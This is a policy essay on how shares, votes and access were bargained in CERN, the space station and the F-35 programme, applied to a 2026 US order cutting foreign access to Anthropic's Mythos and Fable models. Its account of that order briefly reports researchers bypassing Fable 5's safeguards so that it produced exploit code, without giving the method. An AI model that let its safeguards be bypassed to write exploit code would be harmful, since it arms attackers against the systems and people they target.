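When CERN's founders signed its convention in 1953, the world's most powerful accelerator was in the United States, which did not join. No founder was far enough ahead of the others to insist on special rights. The *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) gives each member one vote, which Knowledge Ecology International (2024) describes as the usual rule in treaties. Members' contributions are based on their national income, averaged over three years.

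According to CERN, its members are contributing 1.23 billion Swiss francs in 2026. Germany pays 20.4% of that, Britain 15.1%, France 13.0%, Italy 9.6% and Estonia 0.2%. Each of the 25 members has one vote, so the 13 that pay least could win an ordinary Council vote while providing only 12.5% of the money. A new programme needs two-thirds of all members, or 17 states. The 17 smallest contributors pay 22.7%, and the eight largest, which pay 77.3%, would need a ninth state to block a programme.

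Large contributors have other protections. Admitting a member or amending the convention requires unanimity, and the Council can cap any state's share of a programme's cost. A member can also stay out of some programmes and pay nothing towards them. In the Finance Committee, which advises the Council, votes take account of how much each state pays. The committee's vote on CERN's *Annual Progress Report* (2026) required the support of a majority of states, together paying at least 51% of the contributions. Germany, Britain and France pay 48.5% between them, so even in this committee they would need a fourth state to block a decision.

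Their best protection may be that it is hard to make a government pay for something it doesn't want. In 2024 Germany's research ministry said it could not afford its expected €4–5 billion share of the cost of CERN's next big accelerator, about €16 billion, according to *After Germany lambasts plan from Europe's nuclear research organisation* in Research Professional News. Even if the other members outvoted Germany 24 to 1, they would still have to find the money.

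The largest contributors don't get the most favourable share of the work either. CERN's *Member States' Industrial Returns and Statuses* rates Germany and Britain as "poorly balanced" for supply contracts in the year from March 2026, while France and Switzerland, which host the laboratory, are well balanced. Equality also applies only to full members. India, an associate member, has no Council vote but pays 18.9 million francs, more than each of eleven full members.

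CERN avoids the hardest charter terms because its convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. The United States could therefore benefit from CERN's discoveries without joining, and in 1997 it agreed to contribute $531 million to the Large Hadron Collider as a non-member. The Soviet Union and its allies founded their own joint institute at Dubna in 1956, but CERN had few secrets to keep from them. Proposals for a "CERN for AI" borrow a voting rule from states that had agreed to publish their results.

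### The space station: fixed shares and payment in hardware

President Reagan ordered NASA to build a space station in January 1984 and invited American allies to take part. Canada, Japan and a group of European governments signed an agreement in 1988. A new agreement replaced it in 1998, after Russia had joined the project. The 1998 agreement, reproduced in the Government of Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999), counts the European governments as a single partner and lets each partner own the modules it provides.

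Europe and Japan own their laboratories on the space station but do not get full use of them. The United States and Canada supply most of the power and equipment the laboratories need and receive a share of their use in return. The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1998) between NASA and the European Space Agency sets out the shares.

| Partner | Laboratory space | Power, crew time and common costs outside the Russian part |
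|---|---|---|
| United States | 97.7% of its own, and 46.7% of Europe's and Japan's | 76.6% |
| Japan | 51% of its own | 12.8% |
| Europe | 51% of its own | 8.3% |
| Canada | 2.3% of the American, European and Japanese space | 2.3% |
| Russia | 100% of its own | Keeps the power and other resources it produces |

The space station's partners try to pay one another in goods and services instead of cash. For example, Europe built two connecting modules for NASA in return for NASA launching Europe's laboratory on the Space Shuttle. This suits parliaments because the money goes to firms at home. Partners can also trade or sell their shares of laboratory space and crew time.

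The board that runs the space station tries to reach consensus. If it can't do so in time, its NASA chair decides, but a partner that disputes the decision can refuse to carry it out on its own modules while talks continue. The chair can't decide political questions this way. The United States also gave up the power to change the shares alone, since amendments need every government's consent. It kept overall management of the station, control of the overall safety rules and a veto over additions, and it did not have to hand over technical data if that would break American law.

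Canada accepted the strictest exit clause, and no other partner has one like it. Its robotic arm was essential for assembling the station, so if Canada leaves, it must give the United States the drawings, software and spare parts needed to keep the arm working. The United States would owe compensation for any equipment it took over. Canada's essential contribution gave it a seat and a 2.3% share, but also an obligation not to use its position to hold up the project. A country that supplies an essential part of an AI data centre might face a similar demand.

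#### Russia joins

The existing partners invited Russia on 6 December 1993, and Russia accepted eleven days later. It got far better terms than Europe or Japan. It kept all of its own laboratory space and got half the seats while the station had a crew of three, then three of the seven seats once the crew grew. Europe was entitled to 8.3% of the other four seats, enough to have a European on board about a third of the time.

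Russia had a strong outside option because its own station, Mir, was already in orbit. The agreement cites Russia's experience of long missions as a reason for inviting it. Russia also brought propulsion for the new station and spacecraft that could carry crews, while Europe, Japan and Canada had no crewed spacecraft of their own. Bargaining power was only part of the explanation, because Washington also wanted to keep Russian rocket engineers employed so that they would not sell their skills to hostile governments.

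The United States came to depend on Russia, a partner it had admitted to the space station program. After retiring the Shuttle in 2011, the United States could not launch its own astronauts until 2020 and bought seats on Russian Soyuz spacecraft. The partnership survived Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, partly because neither side could easily run its half of the station without the other.

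#### China builds its own station

China never became a partner in the International Space Station. In 2011 Congress barred NASA from working directly with China without specific permission. The 1998 agreement already let any partner block Chinese use of the station's laboratories, because a non-partner needs every partner's consent. China finished assembling its own station, Tiangong, in 2022.

China's leaders approved a programme leading to a space station in 1992, before China was excluded from the International Space Station. Exclusion therefore did not start the plan for Tiangong, but it removed one reason to change it and let China choose its own partners. In 2019 China and the UN's space office selected nine experiments for Tiangong, involving institutions from 17 countries. Once scientists could apply to Tiangong, control over access to the International Space Station gave the United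 States less leverage.

### The F-35: paying for a place

Eight countries bought places in the development of the F-35 between January 2001 and October 2002, according to the F-35 Joint Strike Fighter Program. Britain, the only level-one partner, paid $2 billion. At level two, Italy paid $1 billion and the Netherlands $800 million. At level three, Turkey paid $175 million, Canada and Australia $150 million each, and Denmark and Norway $125 million each.

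Britain thus provided 44% of the partners' money, but the partners together were minor investors. FlightGlobal reported that in 2001 the programme expected them to cover about 17% of development costs, with Britain getting ten places in the programme office. Britain also helped choose the manufacturer, according to DVIDS, the US military's media service. The Dutch got less for their $800 million. *Amendment Number 2 to the JSF IOT&E MOU*, which revised an early agreement on testing, gave their delegate no vote.

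On some matters the partners had equal standing. The JSF Executive Steering Board's *Decision Memorandum # 5* (2008) recorded a change in planned purchases in the name of all nine defence ministries, including the American one. But the partners had given up their usual right to demand a fixed amount of work for their own firms. Public Works and Government Services Canada's *Joint Strike Fighter Program* explains that companies had to win contracts by offering the best value. This avoided the constant reshuffling of work seen on the Franco-German Symphonie satellites, and it favoured countries with strong defence industries.

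The worst dispute was over technology. *JSF Partners Craft Technology MOU* (Aviation International News, 2006) reports that several partners, Britain above all, feared the United States would withhold the stealth and electronics knowledge they needed to maintain and modify their aircraft. They threatened to leave. Britain signed the next agreement in December 2006, after receiving what its procurement minister called "the necessary assurances" that it could operate the aircraft independently, FlightGlobal reported. Britain had paid the most of any partner but did not get that promise in 2001, and it had to threaten to leave to get it.

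The United States still kept the source code, and a later testing agreement, the US Department of State's *Joint Strike Fighter Program* (2014), made all participation subject to American disclosure rules. Partners rely on US laboratories to update the data files that help the aircraft recognise threats, although some have their own staff there. An F-35 can fly without the latest update, but it becomes less useful as enemy radars and missiles change. Members of an AI consortium would be in a similar position if they held a model's weights but relied on the leading state for the next version.

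#### Turkey's removal

Turkey was buying F-35s and making parts for them. In July 2019 it began to receive S-400 air-defence missiles from Russia, and the United States removed it from the programme within days. US officials feared that operating both systems together would help Russia learn how to detect the F-35.

Turkey's role as a supplier made its removal expensive but did not prevent it. The Pentagon planned to keep using some Turkish parts until 2022 while it found replacements. Congress put savings from the programme towards those replacements and converting Turkey's aircraft for the US Air Force, according to the Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF) Program*. The Government of Canada's summary of a 2025 audit, *Canada's fighter jet transition project is facing significant cost increases and delays*, lists the eight remaining partners, which do not include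 Turkey.

Turkey had already decided by 2010 to develop its own fighter, Kaan, which first flew in February 2024. Expulsion made the project more urgent, but the prototypes used American engines, so Turkey still depended on the United States. It also ordered Eurofighter Typhoons from Britain in 2025. Europe's Ariane rocket, China's station and Kaan all grew out of ambitions that predated US restrictions on access. This suggests that a leader takes the greatest risk when it shuts out a state that has already started building an alternative.

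Leaving voluntarily is costly too. A Canadian official told a parliamentary committee that a departing partner would have to compensate the others if it no longer wanted the F-35, or pay extra fees if it bought the aircraft later (openparliament.ca). Canada's Auditor General said that future contracts for Canadian firms also depended on buying as a partner (openparliament.ca). Canada had spent about $1 billion on the partnership before it announced that it would buy the aircraft. Its prime minister ordered a review of the purchase in March 2025, after that money had been spent.

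### Lipscy: do better alternatives speed up voting reform?

Phillip Lipscy's *Renegotiating the World Order* (2017) tests whether members with good outside options get faster changes to an organisation's rules. Lipscy argues that these options depend on the job the organisation does. If the job requires enormous resources, or works best when everyone uses the same body, dissatisfied members can complain about their votes, but they have few alternatives, so their threat to leave is weak. If several organisations can do the job, members can take their money elsewhere, and the organisation has to adjust to keep them.

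His best-known comparison is between the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Governments founded both at the Bretton Woods conference in 1944, with nearly the same members and closely linked voting shares. They are unusually easy to compare because a country's economic growth should affect its claim to votes in both. But the Fund has few competitors, since few other bodies have enough money to lend to countries in financial crises, while the Bank competes with regional development banks and national aid agencies.

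Lipscy compared members' voting shares with their economic weight over several decades. As he had predicted, shares in the World Bank followed economic change more quickly than shares in the IMF. Japan became the Bank's second-largest shareholder in 1984 but did not reach joint second place in the IMF until the early 1990s.

The comparison is limited because the Fund and the World Bank differ in more than the competition they face. A member's quota in the Fund also affects how much it can borrow, so changing quotas redistributes access to money as well as votes. Later reforms fit the theory less well. A package agreed in 2010, but delayed by the US Congress until 2016, gave China about 6% of the votes in the Fund. A World Bank reform, also from 2010, gave China only about 4.4%. China then founded the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which opened in 2016. This fits the theory better,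 because the new bank works in development lending, where Lipscy expects competition to be easiest.

The result supports the basic prediction of bargaining theory with many more observations than a single case. By Lipscy's reasoning, a consortium that trained frontier AI models would adjust its votes slowly, because few states could afford to build a competitor. Good open-weight models would speed this up, but only if members saw them as a real substitute.

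### Koremenos: when do states limit how long a deal lasts?

Barbara Koremenos studied the clauses that let states end or reopen an agreement. For *The Continent of International Law* (2016), she drew a random sample of 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security from the United Nations Treaty Series. She and her team recorded the problems each agreement had to solve, then checked whether those problems predicted the agreement's design.

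States that were unsure how an agreement would turn out were more likely to give it a fixed duration. An expiry date limits how long a state is bound by a bad bargain, and it makes renegotiation routine rather than a favour that the state which gained most may refuse. An exit clause offers weaker protection, because a state that leaves gives up the benefits along with the burdens.

An earlier article by Koremenos, *Loosening the Ties That Bind* (2001), examines a prominent example, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. During the talks, the United States and the Soviet Union wanted a permanent treaty. Italy and West Germany wanted one of limited duration because they were unsure what they would lose by giving up nuclear weapons. They compromised on a 25-year term, after which the parties would vote on how long to extend the treaty. In 1995 they made it permanent. The fixed term got hesitant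 states to sign, but by the time it ended, most had little desire to renegotiate.

Koremenos's sample shows that flexible terms are common in treaties, so a request for an expiry date in an AI charter would not be unusual. The sample is weaker evidence about whether such terms protect weak members, because she coded what treaties provide for, and a leading state may still dominate the renegotiation. Judging how uncertain governments were also involves interpretation. Few treaties create anything like a jointly owned laboratory, so the sample may miss problems that arise when members have already paid for buildings and machines.

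### The consortia that never formed

All this evidence suffers from selection bias, because the cases available for study differ systematically from the missing ones. Suppose leading states offered twenty charters, ten generous and ten harsh, and other states accepted eight of the generous ones but only two of the harsh ones. Ten consortia would exist, eight of them with generous charters. A historian who looked only at these ten would think that leaders usually make generous offers, when half of the offers were harsh. The historian might also conclude from the two harsh charters that states will accept almost anything, because the eight harsh offers that states refused would be missing from the sample.

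Lessons drawn only from CERN and the space station leave out consortia that never formed, such as the one the United States sought for the Superconducting Super Collider. It designed this giant accelerator and chose a site in Texas, then looked for foreign governments to help pay. Japan, the most important potential contributor, never committed. Congress cancelled the project in 1993, after the government had spent about $2 billion. The project had other problems, including rapidly rising costs, but it is a useful warning to a leader that plans to settle everything important before inviting partners.

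Koremenos's study samples agreements at random from the Treaty Series, which stops a researcher from picking convenient cases but still leaves out agreements that states never signed. Lipscy compares two organisations that have lasted eighty years, so the comparison leaves out any that failed because they could not adjust.

Writers on AI add a second layer of selection, because they tend to choose precedents that resemble the institution they want. CERN appeals to people who favour a shared public laboratory, Intelsat to those who expect American leadership, and the IAEA to those who want inspections. This is a sensible way to find clauses that have worked somewhere, but it is a poor way to estimate how often governments would agree to them. A better estimate would have to start with serious proposals for joint control, including those that governments rejected or abandoned, and compare their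 terms with those of the few that succeeded.

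## Observed in AI: the American lead and foreign access to American models

Governments already bargain over who may use American companies' models, although no group of governments jointly owns a frontier model. In June 2026, an American order cut off foreign users of Anthropic's strongest models, and the dispute over that order is the best evidence so far of how much leverage the American lead provides.

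### Compute, researchers and chips

In October 2025 the United States had AI compute equal to about 1,079,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Abecassis and colleagues. China had 231,000, and the other six members of the G7 had 79,000 between them. The American total was nearly five times China's and almost fourteen times the six allies'. The paper gives the United States 75% of the world total, China 15% and the EU 5%.

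These figures come from a database of large computing clusters kept by Epoch AI, a research group. Epoch relies heavily on public information and estimated in 2025 that it had found only 10–20% of the world's total, so a country that hides its clusters appears to have less computing power than it does. The database assigns each cluster to the country where it is located. An American company's data centre in Norway therefore counts as Norwegian, even though the US government could give the company orders, and chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia count as Malaysian. The UN panel's 2026 figure, roughly 90% for the two leaders together, suggests that other countries have not increased their share much, unless the panel used the same data.

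The allies look stronger on talent, but the measure overstates their strength. Abecassis and colleagues report that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That count would include a researcher born in Paris who has spent twenty years in San Francisco.

Hardware gives US allies better leverage, because American developers still need TSMC's chips and the ASML lithography machines used to make them. But both companies also depend on the United States. ASML makes part of its most advanced machines in California, and the Dutch government, under American pressure, has kept those machines from China since 2019. TSMC earns most of its revenue from American customers and is building factories in Arizona. The United States has also drawn several supplier countries into Pax Silica, a group it leads on chip supply chains. So far,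 it has used these chokepoints more than its allies have.

Withholding hardware also works slowly. An AI company that stopped receiving new chips could run its existing ones for years, while Anthropic's customers lost access to their models on the day the government's order arrived. In a short dispute, an immediate threat gives more leverage than one that would do greater damage over five years. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes how allies lost access and sought it again, but mentions no threat from them to withhold machines or chips.

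### Whether the lead is growing

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones depend on what is compared. Abecassis and colleagues put the lag at more than six months in one place and at three months for certain capabilities in another. Developers of closed models can also catch up quickly. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other developers would match the company's Mythos models within six to twelve months. Five months after Anthropic announced the first Mythos, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and said that it had overtaken Anthropic. Because OpenAI is also American, this narrowed Anthropic's lead but not the United States'.

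In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. If better models speed up the work on their successors, a lead could help a developer pull further ahead. However, the assessment covers only one company, and followers have AI assistants too.

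A lag measured in months can mislead when the pace of progress changes. Suppose a follower is six months behind when the leader doubles its pace. If the follower keeps its old pace, a year later it is nine months behind, but the distance it must cover has tripled, from six months of progress at the old pace to eighteen. If the follower also doubles its pace, the distance stays the same, but the reported lag falls to three months because the leader now covers that distance in half the time. A report that Chinese or open-weight models are "only three months behind" therefore reveals little about bargaining power unless it also gives the difference in what the models can do.

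Followers may also depend on the leader's models to catch up quickly. Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) reported that one US official said Washington considered distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese development called it one factor among several. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

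The disagreement matters to allies because if distillation is the main way China keeps up, any foreign customer could be used to distill American models. The United States would then have a reason to restrict access even for allies. Such restrictions would protect little if Chinese developers would keep up anyway. The newsletter essay *The Mythos Gate vs the DeepSeek Door* argues that withholding a model works only while it is well ahead of the best open-weight alternative, and that this lead is shrinking every month.

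### The access dispute of 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so the company did not release it to the public. Instead, it gave access to about 50 organisations that would use the model for defence, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Most of the organisations were American, according to Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. They soon found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

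Governments without access began to ask for it. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament called for the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to get the model. On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, which first had to meet its security requirements. By then ENISA had an offer but no working connection, and was still negotiating terms, including how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems.

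Also on 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to submit their models for voluntary testing for 30 days before general release. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that the order gives the US government a preview before any other trusted partner. Allies would therefore get access later than the US government even when the process went smoothly.

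#### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order to cut off access for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and its own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

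The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and produced code showing how to exploit one of them. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a senior White House official called export controls a last resort after hours of "begging them" to cooperate. Suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos also played a part, according to a person familiar with the decision cited in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026).

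Anthropic disputed the danger. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the demonstration. If so, China already had the capability shown in the Amazon finding, and cutting off allies did not keep it from China. The task was fairly easy, so the test does not show that Kimi could match Mythos 5. The test also has no bearing on the suspicion about Chinese access to Mythos, which would have worried the government even if Fable's safeguards had been perfect.

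#### London, Evian and Ankara

Britain lost access along with everyone else. It asked for an exemption over the weekend and learned that there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that officials indicated they were more likely to lift the restriction for everyone than for one country. The British government denied that Prime Minister Keir Starmer had sought special treatment, according to *US Export Controls Impact on UK Prime Minister's Advocacy* (Miller, 2026).

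G7 leaders met in Evian, France, a few days later. At the opening dinner on 15 June, several delegations discussed access with the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, a Reuters story based on diplomatic sources, describes a plan to admit "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies. The story doesn't mention anything the partners would have to give in return.

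The first list of trusted partners left the allies out. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reported that on 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. The approved companies' foreign employees could use it too, according to the news site The State of AI. A French engineer at an approved American bank could therefore have had access while the French government's cybersecurity staff had none. On the same day, OpenAI said it would limit its new GPT-5.6, at the administration's request, to partners that the US government had approved.

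Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, a week before NATO's leaders met in Ankara. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) described European allies as frustrated by Washington's reversals, but the official agenda barely touched the subject. The summit would have been a good occasion for the Europeans to demand guaranteed access collectively, as they had made collective demands over satellites in 1964, but by then the more widely used of the two models was available again.

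### How foreign access returned

Foreign customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, but lifting the controls did not by itself give any foreign organisation access to Mythos 5. Anthropic said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access to international partners.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use the restricted Mythos models |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Not yet released | About 50 partners, mostly American, and Britain's testing institute |
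| 2 June | Not yet released | An offer to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries |
| 9 June | The public | A small group of partners for the new Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody for Mythos 5 |
| 26 June | Nobody | More than 100 approved American institutions |
| 1 July | The public | Approved American institutions, with talks about foreign partners |
| 10 September | The public | ENISA too, for Mythos 5 but not the newer 5.1 |

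In August Anthropic found a way to share some of the benefits of Mythos 5 without giving customers direct access to the model. Business customers could have it scan their own code and receive a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but they could not give it other instructions (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). This may be enough for a government that wants safer software, but it is of little use to one that wants to know what the model could do in an enemy's hands.

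ENISA's direct access was also limited. The agency may use Mythos 5 only for defence, and the European Commission confirmed that it did not have Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. The US government was responsible for only part of the delay, since ENISA was negotiating with Anthropic before the June order and waited about ten weeks after the government withdrew it. An ally may need to satisfy both the US government and the company, because a promise from one does not bind the other.

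OpenAI was much faster. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reported that ENISA had access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September. Competition between American companies thus gives foreign governments some protection against a slow or unwilling supplier, but none against the US government, which restricted models from both companies in June.

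By December 2026, the ban had ended, but no public agreement guaranteed allies access to the next model. ENISA was one version behind in September, when its access was last reported. Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, so ENISA would now be two versions behind unless Anthropic has since extended its access. Foreign members of the F-35 programme have a similar problem with updates, but they keep the aircraft.

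### Britain's head start in testing

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested Mythos Preview in April while most foreign governments waited. Its main advantage was experience. According to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it has tracked what AI can do in cyberattacks since 2023. The law firm Stephenson Harwood notes that the institute had given earlier models the same tests, so it could measure how much better Mythos was. Anthropic gained an outside check on a claim that many people suspected was marketing.

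According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the British institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Three days after the launch, the directive cut off British users along with everyone else. A country can therefore help make a model safe to release and still have no protected right to use it.

Anthropic then launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving the British testing institute a chance to test it, although it had given similar American organisations that chance, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which cites the Financial Times. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, called this "just the start of what is to come". He argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead as a security asset, and that no serious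 British strategy could rely on the testing institute for more than another two years. His comments appear in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

McBride may be too pessimistic. On 1 December the institute published results from testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra with their safeguards off. Few governments get that kind of access, and at least one leading company evidently still thought it worth giving. The institute missed one version of one company's model, which does not yet show a trend.

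Testing skill is still a weak bargaining asset, because developers can do without it. If Britain refused to test a model, the company could release it anyway or send it to the US Commerce Department's own testers. Anthropic has since promised those testers earlier and fuller access. Canada's robotic arm was a stronger asset on the space station. British testing would be worth more if a law or treaty required models to pass it before release, or if the institute could find dangers that its American counterpart regularly missed.

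The EU has less experience but more legal power. Since 2 August the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models, including through fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. According to IAPP, a Commission spokesperson said in the spring that it would use these powers to get access to Mythos if needed. ENISA got access about five weeks after the powers took effect. The Commission has not said whether the powers led to this, and talks had begun months earlier, so the timing is weak evidence that they did. The size of the EU market still gives it some leverage, because a developer would not want to lose it. But this leverage works only on the company. If Washington forbade access and the EU fined Anthropic for complying, Anthropic would have to break one government's law or the other's.

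### What Washington gained and how allies responded

The American government could close access in an afternoon, with one letter that stopped a private company from serving hundreds of millions of people. But after Washington allowed access again, ENISA still had to settle terms with Anthropic.

The order also hurt Americans, who lost access to Fable 5 too. Nearly 80 cybersecurity experts asked the government to reverse its decision, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. A government can more easily keep restricting a specialised model with a short list of approved users, as the US did with Mythos 5. Allies should probably expect the longest interruptions in the models that matter most to their security, since these have the fewest paying customers to object.

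Everything Washington obtained came from Anthropic. The company agreed to detect and fix security risks, help set standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. It also trained a new filter that blocks the technique described in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, and promised staff and compute for government research. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick said the two weeks of work had ensured that Fable was in "alignment" with American interests.

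The United States does not seem to have used the ban to bargain with allied governments. No published account shows it asking them for money, chips, votes or policy changes in exchange for restoring access. If it had wanted to bargain, it could have offered Britain an exemption in return for concessions and then let other allies compete for the same terms. Instead it refused to discriminate between allies and lifted the controls for everyone. The episode shows that the United States can withdraw access, but it doesn't show what allies would concede to prevent that.

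The United States may still ask allies for something in return for access to its models. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the White House increasingly judges partners by how much they help the United States win the AI race. A trusted-partners scheme would be a natural way to exchange access for investment, chip supplies or matching export controls. The June ban would make such an offer more attractive, because allies now know that access without a guarantee can disappear. In Nash's terms, the ban lowered their estimate of what they would get with no agreement.

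The ban also gave other governments a reason to improve their alternatives to American models. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited it before the G7 as a warning against relying too heavily on American technology, and European officials renewed their calls for AI sovereignty. Several NATO members had been building their own defence AI since before the ban. The European Commission and ENISA are preparing a secure platform, due by the end of 2026, for testing advanced models built by others. None of these efforts has produced a new frontier developer outside the United States and China, though governments are discussing joint projects.

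Six months is too soon to expect one. Europe decided to build Ariane nearly five years after NASA's first conditional launch offer. European governments may have less time with AI, and a European model would not immediately end their dependence on the United States. American companies design most of the chips in Europe's new AI data centres, so the United States could restrict the supply of those too.

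## Observed in AI: the groupings that exist and who sets their rules

Governments have formed several international groupings on AI since 2024. None is a consortium, but they show whose preferences end up in the text when states with very different capabilities negotiate. The United States runs Pax Silica, a supply-chain initiative, and helped found a network of public bodies that test AI models. Other states have issued appeals without the United States. The White House has also made a safety accord with six companies and no foreign government.

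| Grouping | Who signed or joined | What they promise | Who is missing | Role of the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica | 25 signatories by August 2026 | To cooperate on AI supply chains | China, Canada, Mexico | Founder, host and chair |
| Network of testing institutes | Ten founding members, including the EU | To share research and test models together | China | First chair, now an ordinary member |
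| September statement | 21 countries and the European Commission | Nothing binding; they call for mandatory testing | The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan, India | None |
| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts | The United States, China, Google, Meta | None, but American companies signed |
| White House Accord | Six companies | Internal controls and outside audits | Every foreign government | Convener |

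### What Pax Silica's signers agreed to

The US State Department launched Pax Silica on 12 December 2025 with Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counts 25 signatories by August 2026. Ten of them, including Germany, the Netherlands and the EU, joined around a June summit in Washington, according to techieray (2026) in the AI law newsletter *Ctrl+AI+Reg*.

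The founding text, the *Pax Silica Declaration*, is short and settles none of the eight matters that a consortium's charter has to cover. It has no rules on admitting members, voting, paying, leaving or resolving disputes. The signers "recognize", "encourage" and "seek" various things, but nobody could enforce any of them.

The signers come closest to a promise on access, where they undertake to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology, and they list frontier models as an area for partnership. Six months later, the American ban on foreign users of Anthropic's strongest models covered countries that had signed, and it was still in force when the June summit opened. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* reported that Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who designed the initiative, did not respond to the newspaper's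 questions about Anthropic. A State Department representative told the newspaper that American dominance in technology and protecting critical technologies were "not mutually exclusive".

The loose wording leaves the other signers free too. In January Helberg complained at length about the EU's habit of regulating software and AI. The EU signed in June anyway, and it still gained its new powers to enforce the AI Act in August. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) gives secure supply chains and opportunities for European business as the reasons for signing. The Commission also presented the signature as a contribution to the EU's "tech sovereignty".

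Vague terms also make it easier to recruit members. Helberg told Jewish Insider, in *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026), that Israel and Qatar had never before signed the same document under one framework. They probably would not have signed this one if it had obliged them to do much for each other.

At the June summit, 35 governments signed a second text, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which supports "pro-innovation regulation" and cooperation on energy, minerals, chips and data centres. Like the first, it consists of aims. Signing it did not make a government a member of Pax Silica. Bahrain, for example, signed the statement, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026), but was not then one of the founding declaration's 24 signatories.

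### Who runs Pax Silica

The declaration has no admission rule, so the best evidence of who can admit members is what American officials have done. When Helberg spoke at a Washington think tank in January (transcript in the Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica*, 2026), he had just welcomed Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, expected to welcome India the next month, and was holding talks with other candidates himself. He described the approach as "trust but verify" and said the United States was asking partners to implement "pretty strict standards". The State Department then announced each new group of members. The existing signers may have been consulted, but they have no written right to propose or block a member.

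Pax Silica also has no published criteria for joining. CEPA, another think tank, found it unclear what qualifies a country to take part. Taiwan, the home of TSMC, participates without having signed. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean supports the initiative but reports criticism that it leaves out Canada and Mexico, two of the largest US trading partners.

Decisions follow the same pattern. The State Department hosted the June meeting and Helberg chaired it, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (*Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second "Pax Silica Summit"*, 2026). He announced a cargo-screening system for Panama, a training programme with Stanford University and an economic security zone in Kazakhstan. The US government was a party to all three. When the Hudson Institute's host asked whether the United States would take part in every agreement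 between members, Helberg replied, "right now we're involved in everything". He said other countries wanted this, partly because most of the final customers in the chip supply chain are American companies. He also called President Trump's tariffs "probably our biggest source of leverage".

Bean describes the structure as hub-and-spoke, in which each partner makes its own agreements with Washington. This probably matters more for bargaining than the lack of votes. Europe got most of its leverage in the Intelsat talks by negotiating as a group. Pax Silica's members have far more to bargain with than Europe had then. Helberg said the group has roughly 76% of the world's chip manufacturing capacity, and the Dutch have ASML's lithography machines. But the declaration gives the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea no occasion to set joint terms for the use of what they supply.

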